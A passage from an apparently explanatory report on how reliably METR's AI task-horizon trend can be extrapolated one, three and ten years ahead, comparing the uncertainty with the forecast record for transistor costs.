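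| 89 days | 275 hours | 40 working years | 18 billion working years |

For a forecast one year ahead, the recent trend is a reasonable starting point, and a better one than assuming no change. The fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of about five. Even this range may be too narrow, because METR's first fit was wrong by a factor of at least four after 13 months. A plan that works only if the task horizon is 110 hours next year needs a more precise forecast than anyone has shown they can make. The trend is safest to extrapolate for the kind of task METR used to measure it, which is software work with a clear test of success.

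Three years ahead, the rows differ by a factor of about 100. A user can treat the resulting dates as scenarios and check whether a decision would be sensible under all of them. For a threshold of one working year, that means preparing for AI to reach it as early as 2028 or as late as 2030, with some probability outside that range in case the trend speeds up or slows down. Fits to the models released since 2024 need particular caution because the forecast covers a longer period than the data. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, most of the error in such a forecast would come from misjudging the growth rate.

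The task horizons in the table become meaningless when extrapolated ten years ahead, because nobody could set or time a task that takes a person thousands of years. Ten-year forecasts are very uncertain even for a technology with a long record. The cost of transistors fell by about 40% a year over almost four decades, and Farmer and Lafond's figures imply a further 150-fold fall in ten years, with a 95% range from about 16-fold to 1,400-fold. A user could reasonably have relied on transistors becoming much cheaper, but not on a particular price. AI ability has no comparable record, so a ten-year plan should be based on actions that would be worth taking whether the trend continues, slows or speeds up.
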